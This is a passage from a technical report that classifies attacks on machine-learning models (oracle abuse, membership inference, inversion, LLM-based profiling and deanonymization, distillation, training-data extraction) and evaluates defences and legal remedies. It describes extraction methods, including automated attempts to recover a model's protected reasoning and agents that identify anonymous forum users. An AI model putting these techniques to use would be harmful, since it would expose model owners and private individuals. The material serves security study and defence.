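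*Unstoppable Attack* (2023) does without the search. The attacker uses the target model to label a set of public images, then trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures, to produce an image for any given label. The rival could do this with its 50,000 photographs and the clinic's findings, and would get a generator of typical melanomas built largely from its own pictures. Until training began, its requests and the clinic's answers would be the same as if it were building a classifier.

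The label-only version in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) is simpler still. The attacker creates a set of images with generative AI, has the target label them, and picks one at random from each class as that class's "representative input". The paper warns that such examples may reveal sensitive characteristics of people in the training data, such as a rare medical condition. It is hard to see how they could, since the attacker made the images before querying the target. The target contributed only labels, so this attack is closer to oracle abuse than to inversion.

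Attribute inference can come just as close to oracle abuse. Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020) describe their attacker as using "oracle access" to a classifier, and every query in the warfarin attack also returns a valid prediction. But the warfarin attacker already knows the patient's dose and uses the predictions only as clues to her genes. Suppose instead that a company sold a model that predicted the VKORC1 variant from a patient's dose and age. The attacker could submit the patient's details and read off the variant, as any doctor with an account would. The attacker would learn the same secret, but as a label, without inverting the model.

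## How should a borderline case be classified?

Oracle abuse, membership inference and model inversion need the same query access but differ in most other ways.

| | Oracle abuse | Membership inference | Model inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker seeks | labels for chosen inputs | whether a record was in the training set | a hidden attribute, or an input that fits a class |
| What the attacker already holds | unlabelled inputs | the record, often with its correct label | part of a person's record, or a class name |
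| Measure of success | task accuracy or fidelity of a copy; inputs that evade the target | members found at a low false-positive rate | attributes guessed better than without the model; recognizable reconstructions |
| Who bears the harm | mainly the owner | people in the training set | the person whose attribute or likeness comes out |
| Does the leak depend on individual training records? | no | yes | sometimes |

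The kind of harm an attack causes can determine who deals with it. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019), a Microsoft guide to security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues give model stealing a security rating, which is higher if the model is security-sensitive. They call membership inference "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and leave the response to privacy staff. A misclassified case could therefore go to the wrong team.

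Many real attacks match different columns of the table in different rows. Three questions help classify them. These questions follow from the working definition of oracle abuse and are not an established standard.

1. Does the attacker want the model's answer for its own sake, or for what it reveals about something else?
2. Would the attack work as well if other records from the same population replaced the training records?
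3. Is the model doing the task that its owner offers it for?

An attacker wants an answer for its own sake if they use it as a label for the input that produced it. The rival does this with the clinic's findings, but the insurer doesn't.

To apply the replacement question, suppose the clinic had trained its classifier on 10,000 other patients. The rival would get nearly the same findings, but the insurer's correct "yes" about one patient would be wrong. The attack on warfarin patients' genes would still mostly succeed, because it relies mainly on a pattern in the whole population.

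The task question excludes tricks such as making a joke-rating service reveal its hidden prompt.

A case is oracle abuse if the attacker wants the model's answers for their own sake, an equally accurate model trained on different records would serve just as well, and the model is doing its usual task. The owner must also forbid the use or be harmed by it. If the attacker wants what the answers reveal about the training data, and success depends on particular training records, the case is an attack on training data. Some cases fit neither description.

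### Copying the model first

One of the attacks in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* begins the same way as the rival's. The attacker gets the target model to label a set of pictures similar to its training data, then trains a local copy on the results. To test whether a particular picture was in the target's training data, the attacker runs it through the copy, never the target, and guesses "member" if the loss is low.

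Against one overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for guessing "member" whenever the classifier was right. On two other datasets, where the attacker had relatively fewer pictures to label, the attack did about as well as that simple guess.

Inversion can start the same way. Nguyen and colleagues considered having a face-recognition model label public photographs of strangers and training a surrogate on the results. The target has no class for strangers, so it assigns each one to a person it was trained to recognize. Some of those people resembled few of the strangers, so the surrogate had too few examples of them. The researchers instead trained a generator to produce faces for each person and had the target label those.

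The attacker uses these labels to train a model, even though nobody would want them as facts about the faces. The first stage is therefore oracle abuse, and the second is membership inference or inversion. If an incident report has room for only one name, naming the attack after its final aim is probably better, because that shows whether the attacker was after personal data.

This division is imperfect because the second stage can work only if the labels carry traces of individual training records. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) shows how indirect these traces can be. One attack in the paper tested whether a picture of a red parrot had been in a teacher model's training set. Using only predictions on ten other pictures, it was right 73% of the time. Only two of the ten showed birds. The rest had similar red hues, and training on the parrot had made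 the teacher treat them as slightly more bird-like.

The 73% result is not typical, because the attack used confidence scores and many shadow models, and the parrot was chosen to illustrate the effect. Still, the result means that the rival's stored answers may contain membership information even if the rival never looks for it. The replacement question therefore has to be about the attacker's purpose. The rival's classifier would be as good if the parrot were not in the target's training set, whereas an attack meant to detect the parrot depends on its being there.

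### The same queries with another aim

Label-only membership inference is easier to classify. Choquette-Choo and colleagues imagine a model trained on cancer patients' records to predict how a patient will react to a drug. An attacker who learns that someone's record is in the training set learns that the person has cancer, which the prediction alone doesn't show.

Because the boundary attack borrows its search from evasion, an evader and an insurer could send the same sequence of altered pictures and receive the same labels. The evader would keep the last picture, which gets past the classifier, while the insurer would keep only its distance from the original, as a sign of membership. The first question separates the two cases, but only for someone who knows how the labels were used.

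### Traits of strangers

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to infer personal details from people's online comments. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 infers that the writer is from Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is particularly common.

The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labelling attributes such as age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time. The researchers judged the labels themselves, using search engines and forum names that the model didn't have. The score therefore measures agreement with careful human readers and doesn't directly measure how often GPT-4 was right about the people.

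The attacker wants "Melbourne" itself, as a label for the comment. The training records matter little, since a model that has learned about hook turns can infer the city even if its training data includes nothing about this commuter. Staab and colleagues contrast this with memorization, which threatens only people whose data is in the training set. They also checked whether the models had memorized the comments, and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

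Interpreting a text is also a normal use of a general-purpose model. In these tests, Meta's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so the attempt to profile someone may not have triggered them.

By these answers, the attacker is in the same position as the rival, and the case is oracle abuse if the provider forbids such profiling. But the main harm falls on someone who doesn't own the model and need not be in its training set, and the table doesn't cover such a victim. The profiling is a serious invasion of privacy, even though it is neither membership inference nor model inversion.

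Newer work supports the view that the information comes mostly from the submitted posts. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that links each guess to the posts behind it. The system's guesses were right 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI, a benchmark of invented people, and 84.6% on PANDORA, another benchmark. Removing the cited posts lowered its accuracy much more than removing the same number of random posts. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) considers an attacker who also uses a person's photographs, web searches and maps, so the model's inferences are only part of the attack.

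*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) went further and tried to find people's names. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and gave a summary of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, for $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers acknowledge that people who publish their identity are probably easier to find than people who hide it.

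The replacement question has no clear answer here. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training sets include Hacker News and Reddit, so the models may have memorized information about some of these users. The models did better when allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that memorization was not the whole explanation. *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a model may have been trained on a journalist's columns together with biographical details, which could help it profile the author of another text. If the model recognizes a writer this way, the attack relies partly on a leak from the training data. An outsider would see the same answer in either case, and it is hardly practical to retrain a large language model without that writer's data to find out.

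The task question doesn't settle the classification either. Lermen and colleagues also built a version that splits the work into summarizing profiles, searching for similar ones and comparing candidates. It ranked its guesses by having a small OpenAI model judge which of two proposed matches was more plausible, about 2,500 times in each of 15 rounds. Each step resembles harmless use, and the system identifies someone only by combining the steps.

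### A student that repeats its teacher's text

A distilled student can reproduce text that its teacher memorized. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured this with a 12-billion-parameter teacher fine-tuned on a million web texts. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's token probabilities on the same texts and, for comparison, trained another model of the same size directly on the texts. They counted a text as memorized if a model could continue its first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50.

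The teacher had memorized 1,955 texts that the comparison model had not, and the student reproduced 18 of them. A second student learned instead from the teacher's written continuations, which are closer to what an API customer gets, and reproduced 50. Both students memorized less overall than the comparison model.

*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) reports the opposite result for translation. Student models reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than models trained on those translations directly. Among the translations each model reproduced, the share it could complete from at most three quarters of the source sentence was 57% higher for the students. Yet the students had seen only the 18.4% of original translations that the teacher repeated word for word.

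The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they may not conflict. In both, the student's training inputs came from the teacher's training data. The rival writes its own questions, so it would probably pick up less memorized text.

Suppose the rival distils the clinic's language model and the student model later repeats a patient's note. The rival has committed oracle abuse, and the patient's data has leaked, but nobody has tried to extract it. The three questions apply only to what someone attempts, so they can't be used to classify this accidental leak. If another person prompts the student to obtain such notes, that is extraction of training data through an intermediary.

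Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, describe a harder case. They prompted open models with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models wrote both a question and an answer. Many of these outputs closely resembled examples from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems. One multiple-choice arithmetic problem differed from a training example mainly in its incorrect options. The researchers also trained another model on text obtained this way, and it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

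The harm resembles that of oracle abuse, since a competitor gets training material that the owner paid for. But "training-data extraction" is the better name, because the competitor is collecting the owner's records rather than using the model to label data that the competitor supplied.

Barbero and colleagues tested only open models, because customers of closed ones can't normally control that marker. But they argue that ordinary distillation may also amount to "indirectly training on the model's original dataset". A customer who asks a chatbot a mathematics question can't tell how much of the solution is new and how much comes from a training example. The test doesn't clearly classify a collection that mixes the two.

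### Labels recovered from contest scores

The oracle in Whitehill (2015), *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, is a contest organizer's server rather than a trained model. In many contests, competitors submit guesses for hidden test labels, and the server returns a score. A common score is the AUC, which here is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive example has the higher guess.

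Suppose a contestant submits guesses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 for four examples and gets a score of 0.75. Only one set of labels gives that score: the first and third examples are positive and the others negative. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, and the only mistake is that the first example has a lower guess than the second. The contestant can correct the guesses and get a perfect score. The contestant would have learned less from a score of 1, because three sets of labels would produce it.

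A larger test set has 45 negative and 55 positive examples, and the contestant knows these totals. The examples form 45 × 55 = 2,475 negative-positive pairs, so a score of 0.985 means about 37 pairs are in the wrong order. If any of the seven examples with the lowest guesses were positive, at least 38 negatives would rank above it, which is more than the score allows. All seven must therefore be negative. By the same reasoning, the top 17 must be positive, so one score reveals 24 labels with certainty.

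The contestant ends up with labels, as the rival does, but the server returns only a score, from which the contestant infers them. This is therefore not oracle abuse, and is closer to Bleichenbacher's attack on encrypted messages.

The replacement question doesn't apply, because the secret is a set of test labels and the server need not hold any training records. The case fits none of the three attacks and is better described as "leakage of test labels". The practical threat is limited. Whitehill proved that the number of labellings consistent with any score strictly between 0 and 1 grows exponentially with the size of the test set, so checking them all is feasible only for tiny sets.

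### Giving the model a different task

In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker designs inputs that make a model perform a task its owner never intended. nccdavid's example is an image classifier "reprogrammed" to count squares. The attacker may want to use the owner's expensive computing hardware for free. Researchers have reprogrammed models in experiments, but nccdavid thinks it may be difficult to do this to systems in commercial use.

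Suppose an attacker added a specially computed border to pictures of squares, so that the clinic's classifier returned "melanoma" for an odd number of squares and "benign mole" for an even number. The attacker would want the answers themselves, translated into labels for the pictures, and would care little about which patients were in the training set. This differs from oracle abuse only in the task, because the clinic offers the model for classifying skin lesions, not for counting squares.

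Marshall and colleagues call reprogramming "an abuse scenario" and expect the owner to disable the account rather than open a security incident. Their example is a facial recognition service whose weak access controls let outsiders build it into harmful apps. If the service is still recognizing faces, its task has not changed, so under the working definition this would be a forbidden kind of oracle abuse. Using a skin classifier to count squares, by contrast, would be reprogramming.

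The distinction nearly disappears for a general-purpose chatbot, because its owner offers it for almost any task and counting squares is an ordinary request. The same language model has a much narrower task when it runs a joke-rating service. The classification therefore depends on what the owner offers customers, which many owners describe only vaguely.

### Where the broad grouping works better

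The broad sense of "oracle attack" in ENISA's report and the 2019 NIST draft avoids many of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on what the sender will do with the answers, which the sender may not have decided yet. It also puts both stages of a two-stage attack in one category, which is useful because the model's owner may see only the first stage.

Marshall and colleagues similarly ask designers whether someone could use each way of querying a model to disclose "training data or model functionality". A designer can answer this before the service opens. The three questions are more useful after an incident, when there may be evidence of what the attacker wanted.

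But the broad grouping covers only attacks that gather information about a model or its training data. Someone who uses a chatbot to work out where a stranger lives may learn nothing about either.

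## Which defences work against which attack?

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on membership inference, but it gives no guarantee against copying the model. Defences against copying mostly make it slower, more expensive or easier to prove afterwards. In tests published in 2026, changing a language model's answers usually either did little to stop a student model from learning from them or also made them worse for paying customers.

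| Defence | Effect on copying | Effect on membership inference and inversion | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | no guarantee | limits what any one training record can reveal | less accurate answers |
| Query limits and higher prices | slower and more expensive | little, if the attack needs few queries | heavy users wait or pay more |
| Detection of unusual queries | catches some generated questions | little, if the attack needs few queries | false alarms |
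| Withheld or altered scores | attacker needs more queries | blocks attacks that need scores, but not label-only ones | doubtful cases look certain |
| Rewritten answers | small in most tests | not designed for this | often worse answers |
| Hidden reasoning | removes some useful training material | not designed for this | answers are harder to check |
| Watermarks and dataset inference | may provide evidence afterwards | none | little or none |

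### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. Suppose the clinic could train its classifier with a certain patient's photograph in the training set or without it. Training involves chance, so either training set could produce many different models. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(model in S, with the photograph) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, without it) + δ,

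and the same holds with the two cases swapped. The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much the photograph can change the odds, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, which NIST describes as the probability of an accidental leak.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S contain every model that would lead the insurer to guess "member". If the photograph was in the training set, the probability of getting such a model is the insurer's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

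TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0, an insurer testing whether applicants were in the training set can identify at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or 0.27%, of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If it screened 10,000 applicants, 100 of them in the training set, it would flag about 10 people wrongly and, on average, at most 0.27 correctly. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, the LiRA attack identified 8.4% of members at the same false-positive rate.

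The most common algorithm for training with this guarantee is DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each photograph contributes a change to the model's parameters. DP-SGD caps the size of each contribution and adds random noise to the total. Both steps reduce accuracy, probably most for rare conditions, which have few photographs to outweigh the noise.

No later processing of the model's answers can undo the guarantee. It therefore covers label-only attacks, inversion, and attacks on a substitute model the rival trained on the clinic's answers. However, the guarantee applies to single records. If the training set includes five photographs of one patient, the budget for that patient is 5ε, unless the clinic counts all of a patient's photographs as one record. With ε = 1, this larger budget raises the limit from 0.27% to about 15%.

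Organizations often choose a large ε to preserve accuracy. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, according to NIST. At that value, the formula puts almost no limit on an attack unless the attack's false-positive rate is below about three in a billion. The real leak may be far smaller, because the calculation assumes the worst case. NIST therefore recommends audits, in which the owner plants artificial records in the training set and tests whether an attack can detect them. An audit can reveal a leak, but a better attack might still find one that the audit missed.

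NIST says that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction because it protects the training data, not the model. If private training had changed the weights of the clinic's small logistic regression from 2 and −1 to 1.9 and −1.1, three queries would recover the new weights just as easily. Differential privacy guarantees that the clinic's answers would hardly change if it removed one patient's photograph from the training data, but this doesn't stop a rival from collecting those answers.

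Differential privacy doesn't prevent inferences that would work equally well on someone whose data wasn't used in training, such as guessing a patient's gene variant from their warfarin dose. NIST cites several failed attempts to use it against property inference, which tries to learn a fact about the whole training set.

### Limits, prices and detection

The simplest defence against copying is to limit queries. If each account could send only 100 photographs a day, the rival would need 500 days to label its 50,000. A hospital that screens 300 patients a day would also hit the limit. The limit would not stop the insurer, who may need fewer than 20 queries per photograph.

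Raising the price has a similar drawback. If the clinic charged 50 cents a query instead of 5, the rival would still pay only a quarter of what dermatologists would charge for the same labels, and honest customers would also pay ten times as much.

Request limits also apply to each account separately, and one attacker can have many accounts. Tom's Hardware cites an Anthropic report that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day per account. No per-account limit that allows normal use would have stopped traffic at that rate.

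Providers therefore also look for networks of related accounts. The Tribune reports that OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls and expanded this monitoring after the July campaign. According to Asianet Newsable, the company takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares signs of attack with other providers. These counts measure effort more than success, since they don't show how much data the account holders had already collected.

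A provider can also examine the questions themselves. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on two attacks, using 20 batches of 50 questions from each. SeqKD took its questions from existing collections, mostly of real conversations with chatbots. QEDKS generated questions from templates and then asked follow-ups.

| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
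|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

Two of the detectors recognized the generated questions perfectly, but none could reliably tell the SeqKD questions from honest ones. The last column is weak evidence because it is based on only four honest batches. PRADA's 25% is a single batch, and a detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

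False alarms matter because most customers are honest. Liu and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds to flag roughly 5% of honest batches. If one batch in 1,000 came from an attacker, a detector that caught every attack would flag that batch and about 50 honest ones. A flag could justify reviewing an account, but not closing it.

NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can bypass both query limits and detection. The insurer is also unlikely to trigger a detector, since it may send only one ordinary photograph.

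### Withheld and altered scores

If the clinic returns only the finding, the insurer can't calculate a loss and the rival can't solve for the weights of the small logistic regression. Label-only versions of both attacks can still work, but they need more queries. Dermatologists could also no longer tell from the output whether a case is doubtful or clear.

The clinic could instead return altered scores. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier methods. One changes the probabilities to mislead the attacker's training program as much as possible. Another retrains the target model to spread whatever probability it doesn't give the correct class evenly over the wrong ones. Scores of 0.72 for melanoma, 0.25 for benign mole and 0.03 for everything else might then become 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14.

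If a diagnostic model returns only its top label, such as "melanoma", a rival who uses only labels loses nothing, but a doctor can no longer see the second most likely diagnosis. Shafran and colleagues tried giving misleading answers to unfamiliar inputs, which affects label-only attackers too, but this also lowered accuracy on genuine images.

Many language-model providers used to return token probabilities but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026).

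### A useful answer is also a useful label

Every defence that changes the model's answers is hard to make effective because a rival posing as a customer receives the same answers as real customers. If a finding is good enough for a doctor to act on, the rival can usually train a model on it.

Learning theory makes this precise for one simple defence. Suppose the clinic's model has two classes and the clinic deliberately reverses a random share η of its findings. Wrong labels partly cancel right ones, so the number of labels an attacker needs grows by a factor of about

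1 / (1 − 2η)².

With 10% of the findings reversed, the factor is 1.56, so the rival's 50,000 labels are about as useful as 32,000 unaltered ones. One doctor in ten also gets a deliberately wrong finding. The formula assumes that the errors are random, but errors chosen to do the most damage to a student could have a larger effect.

Jiang argues that any change to a language model's answer that keeps it correct and preserves its meaning also preserves its value for training. Jiang calls this an observation from experiments, not a proof. The experiments, which Jiang named DistillGuard, used a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student from the same developer. The teacher answered 10,000 questions on mathematics, coding and general subjects, and Jiang trained a new student on each altered version of the answers.

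| Change to the teacher's answers | Student: mathematics | Student: coding | Student: chat, out of 10 | Teacher: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | about 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | about 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | about 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

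The last column scores the altered answers themselves, to show how much accuracy honest customers lose. In the middle three rows, customers lost more accuracy in mathematics than the student did. With 500 mathematics problems in the test, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance, so paraphrasing probably didn't help the student either.

Two of the results are less informative than they look. The wrong answers did not harm the student's coding, but they hardly lowered the teacher's coding score either, so most of the "wrong" programs must have worked, and the student had few coding errors to learn.

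Removing the reasoning from a finished answer should leave the final result intact, yet the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The procedure may often have damaged or deleted the result too. If so, the student learned from many bad answers, and its low score makes the reasoning seem more important than it is. A service that hid the reasoning but kept the results intact might give customers much more accurate answers than this procedure did, but also protect the model less.

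### How much the assumed attacker matters

Antidistillation sampling alters answers in a more targeted way. As the teacher model generates text, the method favours tokens that would probably make a student model worse if it trained on them. In the original tests, a student's accuracy fell by about 40%, and the teacher's by 20%.

Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems, but assumed a slightly more capable attacker. Even with one query per problem, an attacker who tidied the answers in simple ways before training recovered much of the lost accuracy. With twice as many queries, the three mildest settings of the defence had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by about five more points if the attacker could use an optional feature that gives customers more control over replies. Some providers offer it, but Anthropic has removed it from its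 recent models.

Libon and colleagues explain why it is reasonable to assume the attacker makes extra queries. The defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so honest customers have to repeat their queries, and an attacker can be expected to do the same. A stronger setting causes more errors, which justifies allowing the attacker more queries. When the researchers set the number of queries this way, the students recovered nearly all their accuracy at the stronger settings too.

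They conclude that calling a defence effective means little without specifying how many queries the attacker can send, how many different questions the attacker has, and what the interface allows. With the same defence, the student model lost 40% of its accuracy under one set of assumptions and only a few percent under another.

Liu and colleagues found that results also depend on how the attacker trains the student. They tested antidistillation sampling and two other methods of altering answers against three attacks, with 1,000 queries each. In eight of the nine combinations, the student's accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less, and in two of those eight it rose. In the ninth, antidistillation sampling against QEDKS, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 59.8%.

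These small changes don't prove that the defences are useless, because accuracy may have been a poor measure of what the students learned from the teacher. With another pair of models, accuracy was 60.7% with 100 SeqKD queries and 60.5% with 10,000. If a hundred times as many answers barely change the score, spoiling some of them can't be expected to change it much either.

### Shared randomness across accounts

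Diao and colleagues try to avoid the cost to honest customers by exploiting one thing that often sets a large-scale distiller apart, the number of accounts. Their method, LADS, uses the fact that a language model picks each token partly at random. The computer generates this randomness from a number called a seed, and the same question with the same seed gives the same answer. For each question, the provider does the following:

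1. Assign the question to one of many groups by its meaning.
2. Count how many questions this account has asked in that group.
3. Compute a seed from the group, the count and a secret key.
4. Generate the answer with that seed, leaving the model unchanged.

An account never gets the same seed twice, so its answers are as varied and as good as they would be without the defence. But the first question about moles gets the same seed on every account, so an attacker who spreads similar questions over many accounts gets answers that resemble each other.

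In the simplest case, the model takes no questions and just produces samples. With the defence, 50 accounts that each collect 20,000 samples get a million in total, but only 20,000 different ones. Diao and colleagues prove limits on the gap between a student model's error on its training data and its error in general. The limit is proportional to 1/√1,000,000 without the defence and 1/√20,000 with it, so the defence makes it about seven times larger. When customers can ask questions, the protection weakens as the attacker's questions cover more groups.

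The language tests used a very large Qwen model as the teacher. The researchers wrote each training problem in ten ways and trained students on the answers.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
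| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (coding) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

LADS removed between 19% and 44% of the improvement, so every student kept more than half of it. The ten versions of each problem probably helped the defence, because shared randomness matters most when questions are nearly identical. A rival with 50,000 descriptions of different lesions might lose less of the improvement. Diao and colleagues accept that an attacker who adapted to the method could weaken it, and they offer no formal guarantee against this.

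The method is "lossless" for someone who uses one account and never compares answers with other users. But two dermatologists with separate accounts might ask about the same difficult case, get much the same answer and mistake this for independent confirmation. Diao and colleagues mention a similar problem for researchers who test a model from many accounts, and suggest giving them separate access. The method also can't protect an ordinary classifier, which has no randomness to share because it always returns the same finding for the same photograph.

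### Hidden reasoning

Providers can return a model's answer but hide the reasoning behind it. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of some models' reasoning. They also mention that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed a feature that adds descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to use these tools.

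Hiding the reasoning works only if customers can't get the model to reveal it. OpenAI tested this with automated attackers that adapted their attempts to the model's responses. In one test, the attackers tried to recover the model's protected reasoning about an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. In a second test, they tried to recover the reasoning behind the current request, and their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. Both results combine attempts by six attacking models.

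IT之家 attributes the improvement to several changes. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning and added classifiers that check what customers send and what the model returns. The API ties each piece of protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the reasoning if someone alters an earlier message. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' reasoning.

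The fall to 0.2% is large, and it is more convincing than a result from a fixed list of prompts because the attackers could adapt. But OpenAI ran the test itself. It also changed the model and the safeguards together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The test didn't measure copying from ordinary answers either. A rival can train on final answers and summaries without the protected reasoning, and in OpenAI's study the exact reasoning gave a student model less of an advantage after reinforcement learning.

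This defence leaves honest customers with less to check. A dermatologist who sees only a recommendation and a short summary may not notice that the model misread the patient's history.

### Watermarks and tests of a suspected copy

A text watermark may help an owner prove copying that they couldn't prevent. It slightly changes how a model chooses words, according to a secret pattern. If a student model trains on enough of this text, it may pick up the pattern, and the owner can then test the student's output for it. Diao and colleagues cite earlier work in which this succeeded even when only a small part of the student's training text carried the watermark.

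Liu and colleagues got much less encouraging results with three such methods. One, called Radioactivity, reports a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so strong a pattern by chance if the student had never trained on watermarked text. A tiny p-value should therefore be good evidence that the developer trained the student on watermarked text. For SeqKD students, the p-value was 0.32 with watermarked training text and 0.36 without, so the method failed to detect the watermarked training.

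The QEDKS result is more worrying because the test would have given the owner overwhelming evidence of a watermark in a student trained on answers with no watermark. The p-value for that student was about 2.6 in 100 million, compared with 2.5 in 100 million for the student trained on watermarked answers. The other two methods didn't reliably separate watermarked students from the rest either. The students had trained on only 1,000 answers, which may be too few to pass on a watermark, but that doesn't explain the false positive.

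Other tests need no watermark. DuFFin, for example, compares the original model's answers to multiple-choice questions with a suspected copy's and measures how often they agree. With 508 questions, Liu and colleagues found that three real copies agreed with the original on 25%, 25% and 47%. Four models that were not copies agreed on 28%, 36%, 55% and 71%, so an owner who accused the developer of the highest-scoring model would have been wrong.

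The comparison was hard because the 71% came from a smaller model in the same family as the original. Models from one developer may well agree because they learned from similar data. But the same problem could arise in real disputes, because companies often build on the same open models and public datasets.

Dataset inference uses the traces that membership inference looks for, this time for the owner's benefit. If the rival copied the clinic's classifier, the copy may be slightly more confident about the clinic's training photographs, even though the rival never had them. The clinic can test for this as follows:

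1. Pick 1,000 photographs from the training set and 1,000 from the same population that the clinic never trained on or published.
2. Send them all to the rival's model and record its confidence in the correct finding.
3. Compare the two averages.

Suppose the training photographs average 0.2 standard deviations higher. That difference is useless as evidence about any single photograph, but with 1,000 in each group it is about 4.5 times its standard error. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 100,000 tests. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced the method in *Dataset Inference* (2021) and reported more than 99% confidence from only 50 training records.

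The two groups must come from the same population, or the clinic could repeat the mistake of the membership benchmarks whose texts differed by date. The result would also be misleading if the rival had lawfully obtained some of the same photographs. Differential privacy protects the clinic's patients but weakens the traces that this method needs, so a clinic that uses it may find it harder to prove that somebody copied its model.

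### Contracts and trade secrets

The owner's most direct legal claim against a copier is usually for breach of contract. The Frontier Model Forum notes that adversarial distillation often violates a developer's terms of use. If the clinic's terms forbid training a competing model and the rival accepted them, a court can rule on the breach without deciding whether copying models is wrong in general.

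A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it may not cover a developer who trains on answers that other people have posted online. A company that opened its accounts under false names in another country is hard to identify and even harder to sue. The owner also has to show what the customer did with the answers, and a reliable watermark or dataset inference would help show this.

Companies have not treated these terms consistently. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation from closed APIs a long-standing grey area. Its author helped build the Olmo models, which learned partly from closed models. The post also says that Elon Musk's xAI distilled OpenAI's models, which came up in court proceedings between Musk and OpenAI.

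Trade-secret law doesn't depend on a contract. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's parameters and hidden reasoning fit this description better than answers that the owner sells to anyone with an account. The Act also expressly allows reverse engineering, and a rival could argue that it did nothing more than that.

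The way an attacker collects the answers may still matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a program to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look up a single quote. A federal appeals court held that public access to individual quotes did not settle whether taking them in bulk was lawful. A model's owner could make a similar argument about millions of answers obtained through fraudulent accounts. However, a model trained on those answers is less obviously a copy of the owner's secret than a scraped database is.

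The federal warnings and threatened sanctions of 2026 concern foreign companies, so they wouldn't help the clinic against a rival in the same city. Sanctions could make it harder for a foreign company to do business, but they wouldn't compensate the owner.

### Data-protection law

Attacks on training data raise a different legal question because the patients have rights that don't depend on any contract with the attacker. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not anonymous data. The clinic might argue that its classifier is anonymous because the file contains only numbers.

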